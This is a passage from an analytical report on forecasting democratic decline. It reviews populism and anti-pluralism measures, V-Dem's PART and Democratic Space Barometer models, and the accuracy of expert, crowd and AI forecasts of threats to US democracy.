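A forecaster who warned about all 30 inexperienced democracies would catch 68 percent of the declines, but only 5 percent of the warnings would come true in any one year, and the same countries would be on the list every year. The list is much more useful over ten years, because each country on it has about a 40 percent chance of a decline, against about 10 percent for the rest. Slow-changing conditions can therefore help identify which countries are at risk over a decade, but they are little help in predicting declines in the next year.

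In an article published in April 2021, Boese and colleagues named Tunisia as a country whose short history of democracy put it at considerable risk. President Kais Saied carried out his self-coup three months later. But Tunisia's history of democracy had been short in every year since the 2011 revolution, so it could not have been used to predict the year of the coup.

It is also uncertain whether a country becomes safer as such a condition improves. When Djuve and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, the estimated benefit of income shrank a little and became less certain, so it was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that part of the link reflects lasting differences between rich and poor countries. This hardly matters for ranking countries, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether five years of economic growth should lower a country's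 estimated risk.

Some models built to explain the past use information that a forecaster could not have. Boese and colleagues include coups from the same year as the outcome, and the share of countries going through an episode at the time, which nobody can know until later scores confirm the episodes. They also allow each decade its own level of risk, and nobody can estimate that level for a future decade. These choices are reasonable in a study of which conditions go with resilience, but a forecaster would have to remove all three and estimate the model again.

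Van Lit matches each decline with one country that avoided one, so half of the cases in a comparison are declines, whereas about 2 percent of country-years worldwide are. The design can show that a condition differs between the two groups, but estimating the probability of a decline also requires the base rate.

A condition can predict autocratization without causing it. If old democracies are safe only because of some unmeasured advantage, their age is still a good reason to forecast a low risk, but surviving another decade wouldn't by itself make a fragile democracy safe.

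To improve on the list of 30 countries, the forecaster needs an indicator that changes from year to year. Suppose each year, in three of the 30, one party wins enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone, and one in five of those countries then starts to decline. Warnings about only those three would come true 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. But they would catch only 27 percent of all declines, so the forecaster would want to keep the longer list as well, with lower probabilities. Elections are the most regular source of such changes, and their dates are usually known in advance.

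## Populist leaders in office as a predictor

Voters can elect a leader who sees courts, parliaments and journalists as obstacles, and researchers have looked for such leaders mainly among populists. If forecasters could recognise these leaders before they took power, they would have a warning sign that changes with each election.

### How researchers decide who is a populist

In the Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk define a populist as a politician who claims that elites and outsiders are working against the "true people", and that nothing should stand in the politician's way because he speaks for the true people. Politicians of the left and the right can make both claims, so the definition covers both Hugo Chávez and Jair Bolsonaro.

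Kyle and Mounk identify populist leaders using a database based on scholarly consensus. Its compilers searched 66 academic journals and a handbook for articles on populism, extracted names with software, read what each source said about the leader and asked specialists to check the list. The final list has 46 populist leaders or parties that held executive office in 33 democracies between 1990 and 2018. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2024) reviewed more than 20,000 pages of academic literature and classed 51 of about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900 as clear populists. Lists made this way may lean towards leaders who did damage, because academics write more about Chávez than about a populist who lost an election and left office.

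Other researchers score what politicians say, but recorded speeches are scarce for poorer countries and earlier decades. Party manifestos are easier to find but can mislead. In *Walking the Talk*, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2023) point out that a standard manifesto dataset gives Germany's far-right AfD 4.08 for favourable mentions of democracy in 2017, and the centre-right CDU only 0.74. They therefore use V-Party, V-Dem's dataset on political parties, for which 665 specialists rated nearly 2,000 parties in 169 countries from 1970 to 2019.

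### Anti-pluralism

Medzihorsky and Lindberg look for anti-pluralism, a weak commitment to the rules that let rivals compete. They think populism is the wrong trait to look for. A party can denounce the elite and still accept that its opponents may win the next election. V-Party's experts rate four signs of anti-pluralism, based on the party's conduct before each election.

| What the experts rate | Weight in the index |
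|---|---|
| Commitment to free elections and the freedoms they need | 2 |
| Whether leaders discourage violence against opponents | 1 |
| Whether the majority's will should override minority rights | 1 |
| Whether leaders demonise their opponents | 0.5 |

The Anti-Pluralism Index is a weighted average of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Medzihorsky and Lindberg call a party anti-pluralist if its index is above 0.43. Britain's Conservatives in 2019 scored 0.87 for demonising opponents, about the same as the US Republicans in 2016. But the Conservatives' commitment to elections and rejection of violence kept their index at 0.35, compared with 0.69 for the Republicans.

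Hindsight may influence these ratings, as it may V-Dem's country scores, but it did not determine all of them, since Erdoğan's AKP, Orbán's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) all start on the pluralist side of the line. This makes the ratings more believable, but it also means that a forecaster using the index would not have flagged the AKP when it first won in 2002, though they would have flagged Chávez, whose party scored 0.95 in 1998.

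### From claiming the people's voice to weakening the courts

A leader who claims to be the people's only voice can present a court that overrules him as a tool of the elite. In *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland describes populism as a strategy in which one dominant leader relies on direct support from a large, loosely organised mass of followers. Weyland argues that such support can disappear quickly, so the leader maintains it by picking fights. He treats rivals as enemies who must never govern, which gives him a reason to rig the next election as well as ignore the courts.

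In Latin America, populist presidents often began by breaking a rule in order to replace the constitution. Weyland recounts in *Populism's Threat to Democracy* that Chávez called a constituent assembly by decree despite legal prohibitions. Evo Morales of Bolivia ignored the special majority needed to approve new constitutional provisions, and Rafael Correa had Ecuador's electoral authorities remove most of the opposition's deputies from Congress. The new constitutions strengthened the presidents and let them run again, and the presidents then enforced the new rules against their opponents.

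### How often democracy declines under populists

Kyle and Mounk counted any fall in Polity's democracy score, which runs from −10 to 10, as backsliding. Backsliding occurred under about 24 percent of populists who took office in a democracy after 1990, compared with 6 percent of other leaders. The populists' ideology made little difference. Freedom House's ratings of rights fell significantly under 5 of 13 right-wing populist governments, 5 of 15 left-wing ones and 5 of 17 that fit neither label.

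Time in office accounts for part of the gap. Populists stayed for six and a half years on average and other leaders for three, so populists had about twice as long in which a score could fall. Per 100 years in office, there were roughly 3.7 cases of backsliding under populists and 2 under other leaders, a ratio of less than two to one. Adjusting for time in office probably overcorrects, since some populists last so long because they have weakened elections.

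The gap also narrows when Kyle and Mounk control for income, growth and civil conflict and look at outright breakdown, meaning a Polity score below 6. Populist rule is then associated with a 13 percent higher risk each year, which would raise a 2 percent risk to about 2.3 percent. However, Polity scores did not reflect some real declines, and showed none in Hungary by 2017. Four years of populist rule are associated with a Polity score 14 percent lower, relative to the average, and eight years with one 29 percent lower, so forecasters should worry more about a populist's re-election than his first victory.

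Cole and Schofer (2023) used different methods and found that populists of both left and right weaken elections, legislatures, courts and the press. They took populists from three independent lists and compared each country with itself over time between 1990 and 2017. Weyland objects that they call the effects substantial without making clear how large they are.

In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Funke and colleagues estimate that 15 years after a populist takes office, income per person is 10 percent lower than it would plausibly have been otherwise. They report that institutions typically erode too. According to a summary republished by Brewminate, they tested this on V-Dem's index of judicial constraints on the executive, using a synthetic control. This method combines data from other countries into a comparison case that followed the same path before the populist took office.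 Weaker judicial constraints would largely not show up in V-Dem's episodes, because the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) leaves them out.

### Weyland's objection

Weyland argues that observers remember Chávez and Orbán and forget the populists who failed. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy* he examined 30 populist leaders in Latin America and Europe and found that six had destroyed democracy. His *Why Democracy Survives Populism* (2024) extends the count to 40 governments between 1985 and 2020, seven of which led to authoritarian rule. He reads the statistical studies, including Kyle and Mounk's and a 2019 study by Ruth-Lovell, Lührmann and Grahn, as showing that populists do substantial damage to democracy in about a third of cases and end it in about a quarter.

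In his account, a populist succeeds only if weak institutions coincide with an event that makes him overwhelmingly popular. The six successes followed three paths.

| Weakness | Opportunity | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential system with a record of instability, such as presidents forced out early | Oil and gas windfall | Chávez, Morales, Correa |
| Presidential system in which leaders can impose irregular changes | Economic crisis and armed insurgency together | Fujimori |
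| Parliamentary system with easily changed rules | Economic crisis | Orbán, Erdoğan |

Near misses support the argument. Carlos Menem ended Argentina's hyperinflation and Álvaro Uribe fought Colombia's guerrillas successfully, but each had only one crisis to solve, and neither managed to stay in office. Guatemala's Jorge Serrano tried to copy Fujimori's self-coup in 1993 and failed. Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia and Silvio Berlusconi in Italy never won a parliamentary majority for their own parties, so they depended on coalition partners who obstructed them.

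The paths fit all 30 cases, but Weyland derived them from those same cases, so the fit does not test them. One path rests on Fujimori alone. Another depends on the oil boom of the 2000s, which no forecaster could have foreseen when Chávez won in 1998. El Salvador under Nayib Bukele would be a better test, since he took office in 2019. It had no oil windfall, and a coder would have to decide whether the country's gangs counted as an armed challenge by more than 5,000 insurgents, Weyland's threshold for a security crisis.

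Weyland also set a high threshold for the outcome. He correctly scores Poland under PiS as a democracy that survived, but its EDI fell from 0.89 in 2014 to 0.69 in 2019, which a forecaster of autocratization episodes would count as an event. Similarly, he judged in 2020 that an authoritarian turn in the United States was very unlikely. V-Dem still classed the country as an electoral democracy in 2025, but its EDI had fallen enough to count as an episode.

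In *Assessing the Risk of Democratic Reversal in the United States*, López and Luna (2021) object that Weyland's focus on institutions neglects structural conditions. Weyland defends that focus in his reply, *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*. In *Populism and Democracy*, Carrión thinks the forty cases should settle whether a populist victory inevitably ends democracy, but not how to define a populist.

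### Populists often win where democracy is already in trouble

Some democracies that declined under populist presidents might have declined under any leader. Protesters drove out two presidents in Bolivia in the decade before Morales won, and three in Ecuador before Correa. Venezuela had two coup attempts and an impeachment in the years before Chávez. *The frenemy within*, an article on populism's dual role, also links the damage done by populists in office to settings that were already unstable.

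Kyle and Mounk recognise the problem and control for each country's past experience of democracy. In other models they compare each country only with itself, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between countries. Neither method accounts for conditions that worsen just before the election. A corruption scandal, for example, could both discredit the courts and bring a populist to power.

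A populist leader's election can help predict a seizure of power even if it is only a symptom of a country's existing problems. But a forecaster who also counts the weak courts and low income that helped the leader win may count the same risk twice. Medzihorsky and Lindberg's results suggest that the two kinds of information overlap. Given one election that was followed by autocratization and one that was not, the anti-pluralism index alone ranks the first as riskier 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for V-Party's populism score and 50 percent for chance. Adding the country's income, growth, inequality, institutions and region to the anti-pluralism index raises its figure only to 83 percent.

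Leakage probably inflates these figures somewhat. The researchers excluded each pair of elections from the data used to predict it, but they kept other elections from the same countries, including later ones.

### What the measures add to a forecast

Medzihorsky and Lindberg's data cover 771 elections in democracies between 1970 and 2018, sorted by whether the party that came to lead the government was anti-pluralist.

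| Winning party | Elections | Autocratizing the following year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist | 193 | 56 | 29% |
| Pluralist | 578 | 36 | 6% |
| All | 771 | 92 | 12% |

A forecaster who warned after every anti-pluralist victory would have been right 29 percent of the time, about two and a half times the base rate. The forecaster would have missed the 36 of 92 cases in which a pluralist party was in office, for a recall of 61 percent.

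These numbers overstate how well the index predicts the start of a decline, because they include re-elections and count a country as autocratizing even if its episode began years earlier. In Boese and colleagues' data, an episode begins in only 2 to 3 percent of years in democracies, so 771 elections should be followed by about 15 to 25 new episodes, not 92. If a quarter of the cases in each group were new, and countries already in decline were excluded, about 9 percent of anti-pluralist victories and under 2 percent of pluralist ones would be followed by an onset within a year. Anti-pluralism would still be a strong signal, but about nine in ten warnings based on it would not come true within that year. Medzihorsky and Lindberg also ran their models on new governments alone, and those estimates are a better starting point for forecasting onsets.

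If populism is the warning sign, the share of declines it would miss depends on how common populists are. The next table applies Kyle and Mounk's rates of 24 and 6 percent to 1,000 leaders.

| Populists among 1,000 leaders | Backsliding under populists | Backsliding under others | Share with no populist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 58 | 89% |
| 100 | 24 | 54 | 69% |
| 250 | 60 | 45 | 43% |

The first row is close to the share of countries that Funke and colleagues found under populist rule since 1900. The last row is closer to recent years, as they estimate that populists now govern more than a quarter of countries. In a model trained on the whole period, populism would therefore look like a minor source of declines, even though it may now cause more than half of them.

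Populist leaders account for a larger share of the most severe democratic declines than of milder ones. Kyle and Mounk attribute to populist leaders nearly two thirds of the democratic breakdowns that started from within since the Cold War in countries with an income of at least $1,000 per person. A forecaster might therefore rely on populism more to judge how far a decline will go than to predict whether one will start.

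The two measures also miss different leaders. Bulgaria's GERB party scored only 0.13 for anti-pluralism when it won in 2009, but the country's EDI fell from 0.72 to 0.59 over the next ten years as the party placed loyalists in the media and the judiciary. Weyland's list of populists does include GERB's leader, Boyko Borisov. Neither a party's record nor a settled academic label helps much with outsiders such as Kais Saied in Tunisia and Pedro Castillo in Peru.

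A newer index describes a whole party system. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki, Angiolillo, Wiebrecht and Lindberg (2025) built it from V-Party's anti-pluralism scores, and it ranges from systems in which every party favours democracy to those in which every party favours autocracy. A forecaster could use it to check whether the opposition is any safer than the government, or whether an anti-pluralist party is close to winning.

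Seat counts could remove some false alarms in parliamentary systems. Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats in 2010, whereas Mečiar's and Berlusconi's parties never had a majority. Forecasters know these numbers within days of the vote. In presidential systems, the same filter would exclude some of the most dangerous cases, because Fujimori, Chávez and Correa all began without control of the legislature and bypassed it.

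## Forecasting models and their track records

Researchers build statistical models that combine many warning signs, such as a populist's victory or an approaching term limit, into one probability per country. They can then compare these probabilities with what happened. Most of these models predict the removal of leaders, including CoupCast, the models of irregular leadership change and the coup forecasts in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* Few predict what leaders do to keep or extend their power.

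### V-Dem's forecasts of falls in regime category

V-Dem's PART project (Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions) estimates the chance that a country will fall to a lower Regimes of the World (RoW) category within two years. Morgan, Beger and Glynn introduced the project in *Varieties of Forecasts* (2019) and wrote that no public system for forecasting such falls had existed until then. They gave Hungary and Poland as recent examples.

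According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, PART covers 169 countries and uses more than 400 variables for the years since 1970. The variables come from V-Dem's own data, UN figures on income and population, and datasets on armed conflict, ethnic groups' access to power, and coups. The coup data are Powell and Thyne's, which leave out self-coups. PART's data therefore include a direct record of past attempts to overthrow leaders, but reflect past self-coups only where these lowered V-Dem's scores.

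PART's forecast is the simple average of three models' risk estimates. The first model is a logistic regression with an elastic net, a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables and sets many of them to zero. The second is a random forest, and the third builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. V-Dem prefers the average because it smooths out differences between the models and is more accurate.

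To test PART, V-Dem researchers trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009 and used data for 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012. They then added a year to the training data, forecast 2012 and 2013, and continued in the same way.

In test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, PART had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45. The AUC-ROC means that in 85 percent of pairs made up of a country that fell and one that didn't, PART gave the higher risk to the country that fell, compared with 50 percent for guessing. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision of a warning list as the forecaster lengthens it until it includes every country that fell. A forecast that gave every country the base rate would have an AUC-PR of about 0.04.

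PART's AUC-PR of 0.45 is more impressive than its AUC-ROC. If 7 of 169 countries fell and a model ranked 24 safe countries above all seven, its AUC-ROC would still be 0.85, but its AUC-PR would be only 0.14 because its first 24 warnings would all be false. A score of 0.45 means that many of the countries that fell were near the top of PART's list.

Some features of the test make the model look better than it is. A closed autocracy is already in the lowest category and can't fall, so it is easy to predict. If 30 of the 169 countries were closed autocracies, a model that used only this fact would have an AUC-ROC of about 0.59. The test also uses scores from V-Dem's twelfth release, which were influenced by expert judgments and recalculations made after the outcomes were known. Because the two-year windows overlap, a fall in 2013 counts in two of them, so the test contains fewer separate events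 than it appears to.

V-Dem's accuracy figures for PART combine all adverse regime transitions, whether a president, a general or a foreign army caused them, so they don't measure how well the model predicts power grabs by sitting leaders.

*The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* (Ferrari 2020) reports that its model gave Nicaragua a 10 percent chance of becoming a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020, the country's highest risk since 2011. Three quarters of the model's scores lay between 3.8 and 5.6 percent, so Nicaragua's was about twice the usual figure. For most countries, then, the forecast is hardly different from the base rate, and the useful information is in the few high scores.

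Ferrari explained Nicaragua's high score by citing the three of nine V-Dem indices that had fallen most. This is a reasonable account of what was going wrong there, but it doesn't show why the model gave that score. V-Dem warns that the models are too complex to identify which variables drive a prediction, and that its charts of the indices are only descriptive.

PART's last published forecasts cover 2022–2023, which its dashboard still presents as the current window. Anyone with a copy could now score them against V-Dem's categories for those years, but no one seems to have published a scorecard. The forecasts also ended before the most prominent recent case, the United States' fall from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, which is an adverse regime transition by PART's definition. V-Dem's annual report still includes a watchlist (Nord et al. 2026).

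### Forecasts for six areas of democracy

V-Dem's other system replaces the regime categories with six narrower measures. In *Democratic Space Barometer*, Beger, Maxwell and Morgan forecast "closing" and "opening" events, meaning a fall or rise in a V-Dem index that exceeds a threshold from one year to the next. They derived a separate threshold for each measure from the data.

| Area | What the V-Dem index covers |
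|---|---|
| Associational | Freedom of civil society groups |
| Economic | Public corruption |
| Electoral | Elections and opposition parties as a check on government |
| Governing | The legislature and courts as a check on the executive |
| Individual | Equality before the law and personal liberty |
| Informational | Media freedom and freedom of expression |

Twelve random forests make the forecasts, one for openings and one for closings in each area. A country's probabilities of an opening, a closing and neither add up to more than 100 percent because it can have both kinds of event within two years. For example, if the chance of a closing is 30 percent and the chance of an opening is 20 percent, and the two are independent, the chance of neither is 56 percent and the total is 106 percent. Beger and colleagues suggest that high probabilities of both events may mark a country at a crossroads.

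The Barometer's governing area comes closest in either system to forecasting executive aggrandizement. Packing a constitutional court should lower the governing index soon afterward, whereas V-Dem did not class Hungary as an electoral autocracy until 2018. But the Barometer counts only large changes within a single year. A leader who weakened the courts by slightly less than the threshold every year would never cause a closing event, however weak the courts became over a decade. The index also doesn't show who caused a decline, so a junta that closes parliament causes the same event as a president who does.

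The Barometer was designed for aid workers. Its six areas come from workshops that the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, held with donors and their partners in 2016. According to *The Closing Space Barometer*, published by CEPPS, a consortium of such organisations, the United States Agency for International Development funded the toolkit, which includes exercises for planning programmes. The Barometer's makers evaluated its forecasts in a separate methods report, and the dashboard gives no accuracy figures.

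The Barometer's last forecast window is also 2022–2023, and V-Dem's overview of the two systems still describes forecasts for 2020–2021. *Forecasting Shifts in Democratic Governance*, a 2026 conference paper, reviews the Barometer project. A published comparison of the Barometer's forecasts with later events would be particularly useful because it would include the years after the pandemic, which neither system's designers had seen when they chose their methods.

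### Seven events in 169 countries

Morgan and colleagues put a country's chance of an adverse regime transition at roughly 4 percent over any two-year period, or about seven events among 169 countries. Suppose a forecaster warns about 20 countries and five of them have a transition. The table compares these warnings with a model that gives every country a zero chance and one that gives every country the base rate. The forecaster's mean squared error is based on a 25 percent chance for each of the 20 countries and 1.3 percent for every other country.

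| Forecast | Precision | Recall | Share correct | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | None | 0% | 96% | 0.041 |
| Base rate for every country | None | 0% | 96% | 0.040 |
| List of 20 with five hits | 25% | 71% | 90% | 0.034 |

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The list has the lowest share of correct predictions because of its 15 false alarms, but its mean squared error is about 15 percent lower than the base rate's. It is also far better than chance, because 20 countries picked at random would include fewer than one of the seven on average.

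A single forecast window still isn't enough to rank two good models. If a rival list of 20 had four hits, the difference would be one country, and a coup that failed for lack of fuel could reverse the ranking. V-Dem reports that the yearly rate of events in its data varies from 1.4 to 10 percent, which would be between two and 17 countries. The same list could therefore look excellent in a period with few events and poor in one with many.

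The 4 percent figure may be too low for a two-year window. Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022) rebuilt PART's target for a student project, *Data for Democracy*, and counted 335 regime changes against nearly 7,700 country-years without one, or 4.2 percent. They describe their models as predicting a change in a given year. If 4.2 percent is the yearly rate, the chance over two years is about 8 percent, and a forecaster should expect about 14 events. The list of 20 would still have a precision of 25 percent, but its recall would fall from 71 to 36 percent.

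Warode and colleagues trained two models on the years up to 2015 and tested them on 2016 to 2020. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups of cases, did better in the test. The three variables the other model used most all concerned elections, including the independence of the election authority. Sitting leaders are often behind changes to an election authority, but the variable may also be useful simply because V-Dem uses the quality of elections to sort countries into categories.

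### Forecasts of self-coups and forecasts over a decade

The only model found so far that treats self-coups as a separate event is in a 2025 conference abstract by Djuve. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes monthly forecasts of coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and incumbent-guided liberalization. The models are trained on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years in the Historical Regimes Data. Djuve compares models built around particular themes with a baseline that uses the short list of predictors from the earlier study of regime breakdown since the French Revolution. Combined models give forecasts for every country over the next three years.

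Djuve calls the models high-performing, but the abstract contains no accuracy figures. Separating the types of breakdown is an advance for forecasters interested in leaders, because the same conditions don't predict every type. Even a very good model would give tiny monthly probabilities nearly everywhere, because at Goldsmith's rate a self-coup occurs in about one in 900 country-months. The historical data also omit self-coups that failed.

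In 2007, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used a simple statistical model and the UN's population projections to make forecasts for the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Cincotta later scored the forecasts himself in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021). Since the early 1970s, countries with more than 5 million people and a young population have often lost the top rating, "Free", in Freedom House's annual survey. Countries have been more likely to gain and keep the rating once their median age passes about 26. Cincotta argues that a very young population creates more demand for schools and jobs than the government can meet.

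| Countries | Forecast | What happened by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, Ghana, Mali | All would lose the Free rating | Mali and Benin lost it; Ghana kept it |
| Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Egypt | At least one would become Free | Tunisia did in 2014 |
| Ecuador, Colombia, Venezuela | At least one would become Free | None did, and Venezuela fell to Not Free |

The Mali forecast deserves credit because many analysts thought democracy there was secure. According to Cincotta, regional experts mostly dismissed the North African forecast, which proved correct, but found the South American one plausible, even though it turned out to be wrong.

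However, three forecasts are too few to validate the theory. A forecast that "at least one" of five countries will become Free is also easier to meet than it sounds. If each had only a 15 percent chance, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Cincotta lists ten countries outside West Africa that lost the Free rating in the same decade, including Hungary, Serbia, India and Mexico, and the forecasts covered none of them. Hungary and Serbia have old populations, so they would have counted as safe under the theory.

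Cincotta's forecasts predict a country's rating, not how it will change, so they don't distinguish Mali, where soldiers took power, from Benin, where electoral freedoms eroded under an elected government. They also don't support his advice that aid programmes should be cautious about limiting central governments' power in countries with very young populations. A young population may make democracy fragile, but this doesn't show that a stronger executive would make it safer. Boese and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to survive a decline if their courts could constrain the executive.

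### How well experts forecast events in the United States

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues for the probability of specific events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little, who wrote the critique of expert scores with Anne Meng, checked the experts' forecasts for 69 events that would be bad for democracy. On average, the experts gave these events a 45 percent chance, but only 22 percent happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average forecast was 44 percent, and 11 percent of the events happened.

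When experts thought an event was very unlikely, they were usually right. Events they gave less than a 10 percent chance happened 3 percent of the time. Their errors were larger for events they thought more likely. Events they rated at 40 to 50 percent happened less than a quarter of the time, and those they rated above 90 percent happened only 61 percent of the time. Specialists in American politics and experts who had completed ten or more surveys were more accurate than the rest. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings were the least accurate.

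The experts' individual forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.20. Little's benchmark is 0.25, the score for forecasting 50 percent every time. Giving every event the actual base rate of 22 percent would score about 0.17, which is harder to beat. The typical expert did worse than this, and the median of all the experts only matched it. Nobody could have known the base rate in advance, but a forecaster could have guessed that most alarming events don't happen.

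Little then corrected the forecasts for past pessimism. Using the median and the correction together lowers the error to 0.10, a large improvement. The correction appears to use the same 69 events on which Little scores it, so it would probably help less with new ones. In the November 2024 forecasts, the correction lowers the chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70 to 41 percent, and the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50 to 14 percent.

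The correction does not lower every warning. Of the 16 events that the median expert rated above 75 percent, 13 happened, compared with one of the 40 rated below 50 percent. A forecaster can therefore take near-certainty among the experts seriously and treat a median of 50 or 60 percent as a fairly low probability.

These results come from one country, and many of the events, such as the indictment of a president's son and statements about mail votes, were much smaller than a seizure of power. The results still bear on the dispute over V-Dem's scores, because they show political scientists overestimating the likelihood of bad events in a democracy they know well. But forecasting an event is a different task from rating a year that has already ended, and experts who are too pessimistic in one may not be in the other.

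### Crowds and AI forecasters

In December 2025 Bright Line Watch started the U.S. Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Forecasters don't bet money, but the most accurate share $10,000 in prizes. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had already occurred, four of them before the index began. Forecasters also answer the same questions for 2027–2028.

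The five events that the crowd thought most likely all happened, as did two to which it gave 13 and 7 percent. In those two cases, the crowd missed qualifying events that had already taken place. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign, and Nancy Lacore, who had recently led the Navy Reserve, had filed to run for the House of Representatives in January 2026.

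Two AI forecasting services, Preseen and FutureSearch, spotted Lacore's candidacy and gave the question a probability of 99 or 100 percent, which led Metaculus to resolve it. FutureSearch also found the government contract that settled the other question. On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities based on evidence that Bright Line Watch didn't consider sufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98 percent probability that a state had repealed a law protecting people from abusive lawsuits, while the crowd gave 3 percent.

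The crowd and the AI services agree much more about 2027–2028, when no event can have happened yet. The correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast is 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. They still differ on whether the president or another official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order. The crowd's forecast is 45 percent, and the three AI services' forecasts are between 11 and 17 percent. Agreement on the other questions isn't evidence of accuracy, since the AI services may have used the same news as the crowd and perhaps the crowd's own forecasts.

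The AI services have good records in general forecasting contests. Preseen finished third and Mantic ninth among more than 1,200 entrants in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Those contests cover many subjects with short deadlines. Nobody can score the longer forecasts about democracy until the end of 2028.

Bright Line Watch also separates the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds. Experts give about a 50 percent chance that the Justice Department will announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure in 2027–2028 and, if it does, a 79 percent chance that charges follow. This implies a 39 percent chance of charges, but experts give only a 7 percent chance of a conviction by 2030. The same method works for self-coups. At Goldsmith's rate, the average country has about a 6.5 percent chance of a self-coup attempt over five years, and if 80 percent succeed,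 the chance of a successful one is about 5 percent. A forecaster who learns that the army has turned against the president can lower the estimated chance of success without changing the estimated chance of an attempt.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises several doubts about the index. Bright Line Watch chose the questions in 2025, when certain abuses were in the news, so the index might make that year look worse than earlier ones. According to the post, this also makes the figures for 2021 to 2024 less trustworthy, because Metaculus filled them in afterwards by checking which of the 2025 questions would have come true. A group of partisans could also join the site and push the forecasts in one direction. Prediction markets with real money would resist this better, because other traders would profit by betting against the partisans. The post suggests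 copying some of the questions to two such markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

### A model for declines that leaders cause

None of these systems forecasts when a sitting leader will begin to erode a democracy. A modeller could build such a forecast from V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) data.

Each case would be one democracy in one year, excluding those where ERT had already confirmed an autocratization episode by that date. 1970 is a sensible start because V-Dem's ratings of parties begin then. Some of these democracies will have begun to decline before anyone could confirm it. The modeller should keep them in the test but count any warning about them as late, rather than as a hit or a false alarm, and report how many there were.

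The label is "yes" if an episode that the incumbent caused begins within the next two years. To decide who caused an episode, the modeller could start with van Lit's 50 declines from 1990 to 2021, apply the filters for incumbent-led cases, and read the history of the doubtful ones. Declines that soldiers or foreign armies started count as "no". A second model trained on self-coup attempts from Goldsmith's or the Cline Center's list would help cover failed attempts, which ERT can miss.

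Two years is a practical horizon because V-Dem publishes each year's scores the following March. A forecast made in March 2027 would use data for 2026 and cover 2027 and 2028.

The number of predictors has to be small because the first training period below would contain perhaps 25 events, and a common rule of thumb is about ten events per predictor. PART can use 400 variables partly because it covers every kind of fall in every kind of regime, which gives it more events. Five or six candidate predictors with an elastic net would be plenty here.

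- The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI)
- The courts' ability to constrain the executive
- The country's past experience of democracy
- Income per person
- The governing party's anti-pluralism
- Whether that party has enough seats to change the constitution alone

The model should leave out the past year's change in the Electoral Democracy Index, because the coding rules of the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset make a recent fall appear to lower the risk. V-Party's ratings end in 2019, so for a live forecast the modeller would have to rate newer governing parties, ideally using V-Party's questions and several coders who don't know the model's other inputs.

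Forecasting models may need to represent the effect of income with a curve instead of a straight line. Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, studied V-Dem data for 113 countries and found that the direction of the link between income and democracy changes with a country's level of development. Their linear model showed no direct link. Their flexible model, based on small neural networks, was about 10 percent more accurate out of sample than the best linear one. However, it predicted yearly levels of democracy, which provide far more training data than a few dozen onsets.

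A model has to be tested on later years than those it was trained on, and trained only on windows whose outcomes were known at the time of the forecast. An onset in ERT can take years to confirm, so the modeller should leave a five-year gap between the training and test periods.

| Latest data used | Last training window | Years forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2003–2004 | 2010–2011 |
| 2011 | 2005–2006 | 2012–2013 |
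| 2013 | 2007–2008 | 2014–2015 |
| 2015 | 2009–2010 | 2016–2017 |
| 2017 | 2011–2012 | 2018–2019 |

The windows don't overlap, so each onset counts once. From 2016 onwards, the modeller can also keep hindsight out of the scores by using the V-Dem data released at the time.

The simplest useful baseline assigns one probability to democracies with an anti-pluralist party in government and another to the rest. The modeller would recalculate both for each window, using only its training years. If the full model's mean squared error across the five windows isn't lower than the baseline's, or is lower only because of a single window, the extra predictors aren't helping. The modeller should also compare how many onsets each method catches with the same number of warnings.

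Even this test would be weak. Van Lit's list has about 1.6 onsets a year, so the ten test years would contain about 16. With roughly 80 democracies in each window, those onsets would be spread across 400 forecasts. If the model flagged eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. An improvement of 10 percent, like the one Coppedge and colleagues found, would be impossible to detect.

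Publishing new forecasts each March would add evidence slowly. An onset in 2028 may not be settled until V-Dem releases its data for 2033, so a forecast made in March 2027 might not get its final score until March 2034. The modeller could also forecast whether the EDI will fall by at least 0.05 within two years, and score that forecast in March 2029.

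## South Korea's martial law of December 2024 and the forecasts before it

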